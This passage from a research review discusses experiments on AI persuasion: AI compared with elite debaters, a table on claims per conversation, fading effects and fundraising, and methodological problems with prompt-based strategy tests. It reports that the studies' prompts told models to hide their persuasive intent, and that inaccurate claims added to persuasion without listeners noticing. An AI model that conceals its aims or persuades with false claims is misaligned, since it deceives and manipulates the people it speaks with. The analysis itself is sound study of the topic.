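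All eight prompts told the models to hide that they were trying to persuade. Listeners in a debate know what the other side wants, so they might react differently to a model that leads them step by step towards a pledge.

### The same strategy at human speed

If information density explains why the information prompt works, a model should become less persuasive when it has less room for claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the prompt the same and limiting how much and how fast a model could write.

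They first compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and they could earn cash bonuses. AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. (The gap is 6.0 points in an analysis that uses AI's results from the first experiment alone.)

Next, 43 of the debaters had about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they did about one point better, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also made a constrained version of the AI that wrote messages about as long as the debaters' and took about as long to send them.

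| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Opinion change compared with unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 5 | −4.1 points |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | About 12 | −4.2 points |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | |

The coached debaters and the constrained AI tied. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much they changed opinions. The number of claims also predicted opinion change better than the number of words did when both were analysed together.

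The tie doesn't quite fit this explanation. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, so it should have won if only the number of claims mattered. The debaters may have chosen better claims or done something else well that the count doesn't measure. The limit also changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. People who talked to the constrained AI found its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less, but they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less.

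Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim could add a little to the case. A long list could be more likely to include the one claim that matters to a particular listener. Or listeners could take its length as a sign that the case is strong, which would be a peripheral cue in Petty and Cacioppo's theory.

That theory predicts that opinions based on such cues fade faster. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect didn't fade faster than theirs, which counts a little against the third reason, but both remaining effects were too small for the comparison to show much.

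The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, which suggests that inaccurate claims also contributed to persuasion.

Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or open questions did about as well as those who said they had relied on facts. They chose their own approach, so the comparison isn't randomized. The result may still mean that the advantage of information depends on producing a lot of it quickly, which a person writing 54 words every minute and a half can't do.

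AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers. The AI always used the same prompt, with an instruction to explain what a donation achieves, so this experiment doesn't show whether another strategy would have raised more.

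### What an instruction changes

These experiments randomly assign a prompt rather than a category of strategy. The information prompt changed how many claims a model made, how many of them were wrong and how often it appealed to moral values. Any of these changes could have affected readers. More claims usually take more words, so the prompt may also have changed how long people spent reading.

Suppose researchers prompt one model to give facts about free buses and another to tell a story about a passenger. The first gives six reasons in 200 words, and the second uses 200 words to describe a pensioner and gives one reason. If the first is more persuasive, the cause could be the type of appeal or the number of reasons. An annotator who labels the conversations will find evidential appeals in one group and emotional appeals in the other, but she can't tell from the labels which difference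 mattered.

A model may also fail to follow its instructions, or may already use the strategy without them. Researchers can sometimes correct for this by dividing the prompt's effect by the change it causes in the share of conversations that use the strategy. If a storytelling prompt moves opinion by 1 point and raises the share of conversations with a story from 20 to 70 percent, the estimated effect of a story is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 points.

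The correction works only if the prompt changes nothing else that affects the result. Suppose the prompt also makes the model leave out four facts, each of which would have added 0.3 points. Leaving them out lowers the result by 1.2 points, so the stories must have added 2.2 points to produce a net gain of 1 point. The real effect of a story would then be 2.2 ÷ 0.5 = 4.4 points, more than twice the first estimate.

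For the information prompt, the correction can give absurd results. Suppose 97 percent of conversations contain an evidential appeal with the plain prompt and 99 percent with the information prompt. The information prompt's advantage was 2.26 points. Dividing that by the 0.02 difference in proportions gives 113, so a single evidential appeal would have to move opinion by 113 points on a 100-point scale. In that case, the prompt must have worked by changing something other than whether an evidential appeal was present, such as how much evidence the model gave.

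In the petition experiment, the researchers checked whether each prompt worked as intended by asking participants how strongly they had experienced the effect its strategy was meant to produce, such as regret at the thought of not signing. Most prompts scored highest on the questions about their own strategy. This suggests that the models followed their instructions, but it doesn't show that the prompts were otherwise alike.

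A better test of the categories would keep length and the number of claims the same, use many different messages for each strategy, and have people check both the labels and the facts. Petty and colleagues controlled the number of reasons in the razor experiment, but that would be harder with emotional appeals. A story about the pensioner with six checkable claims about bus fares would be labelled both emotional and evidential, so the two groups of messages would no longer differ in the way the researchers wanted to test.
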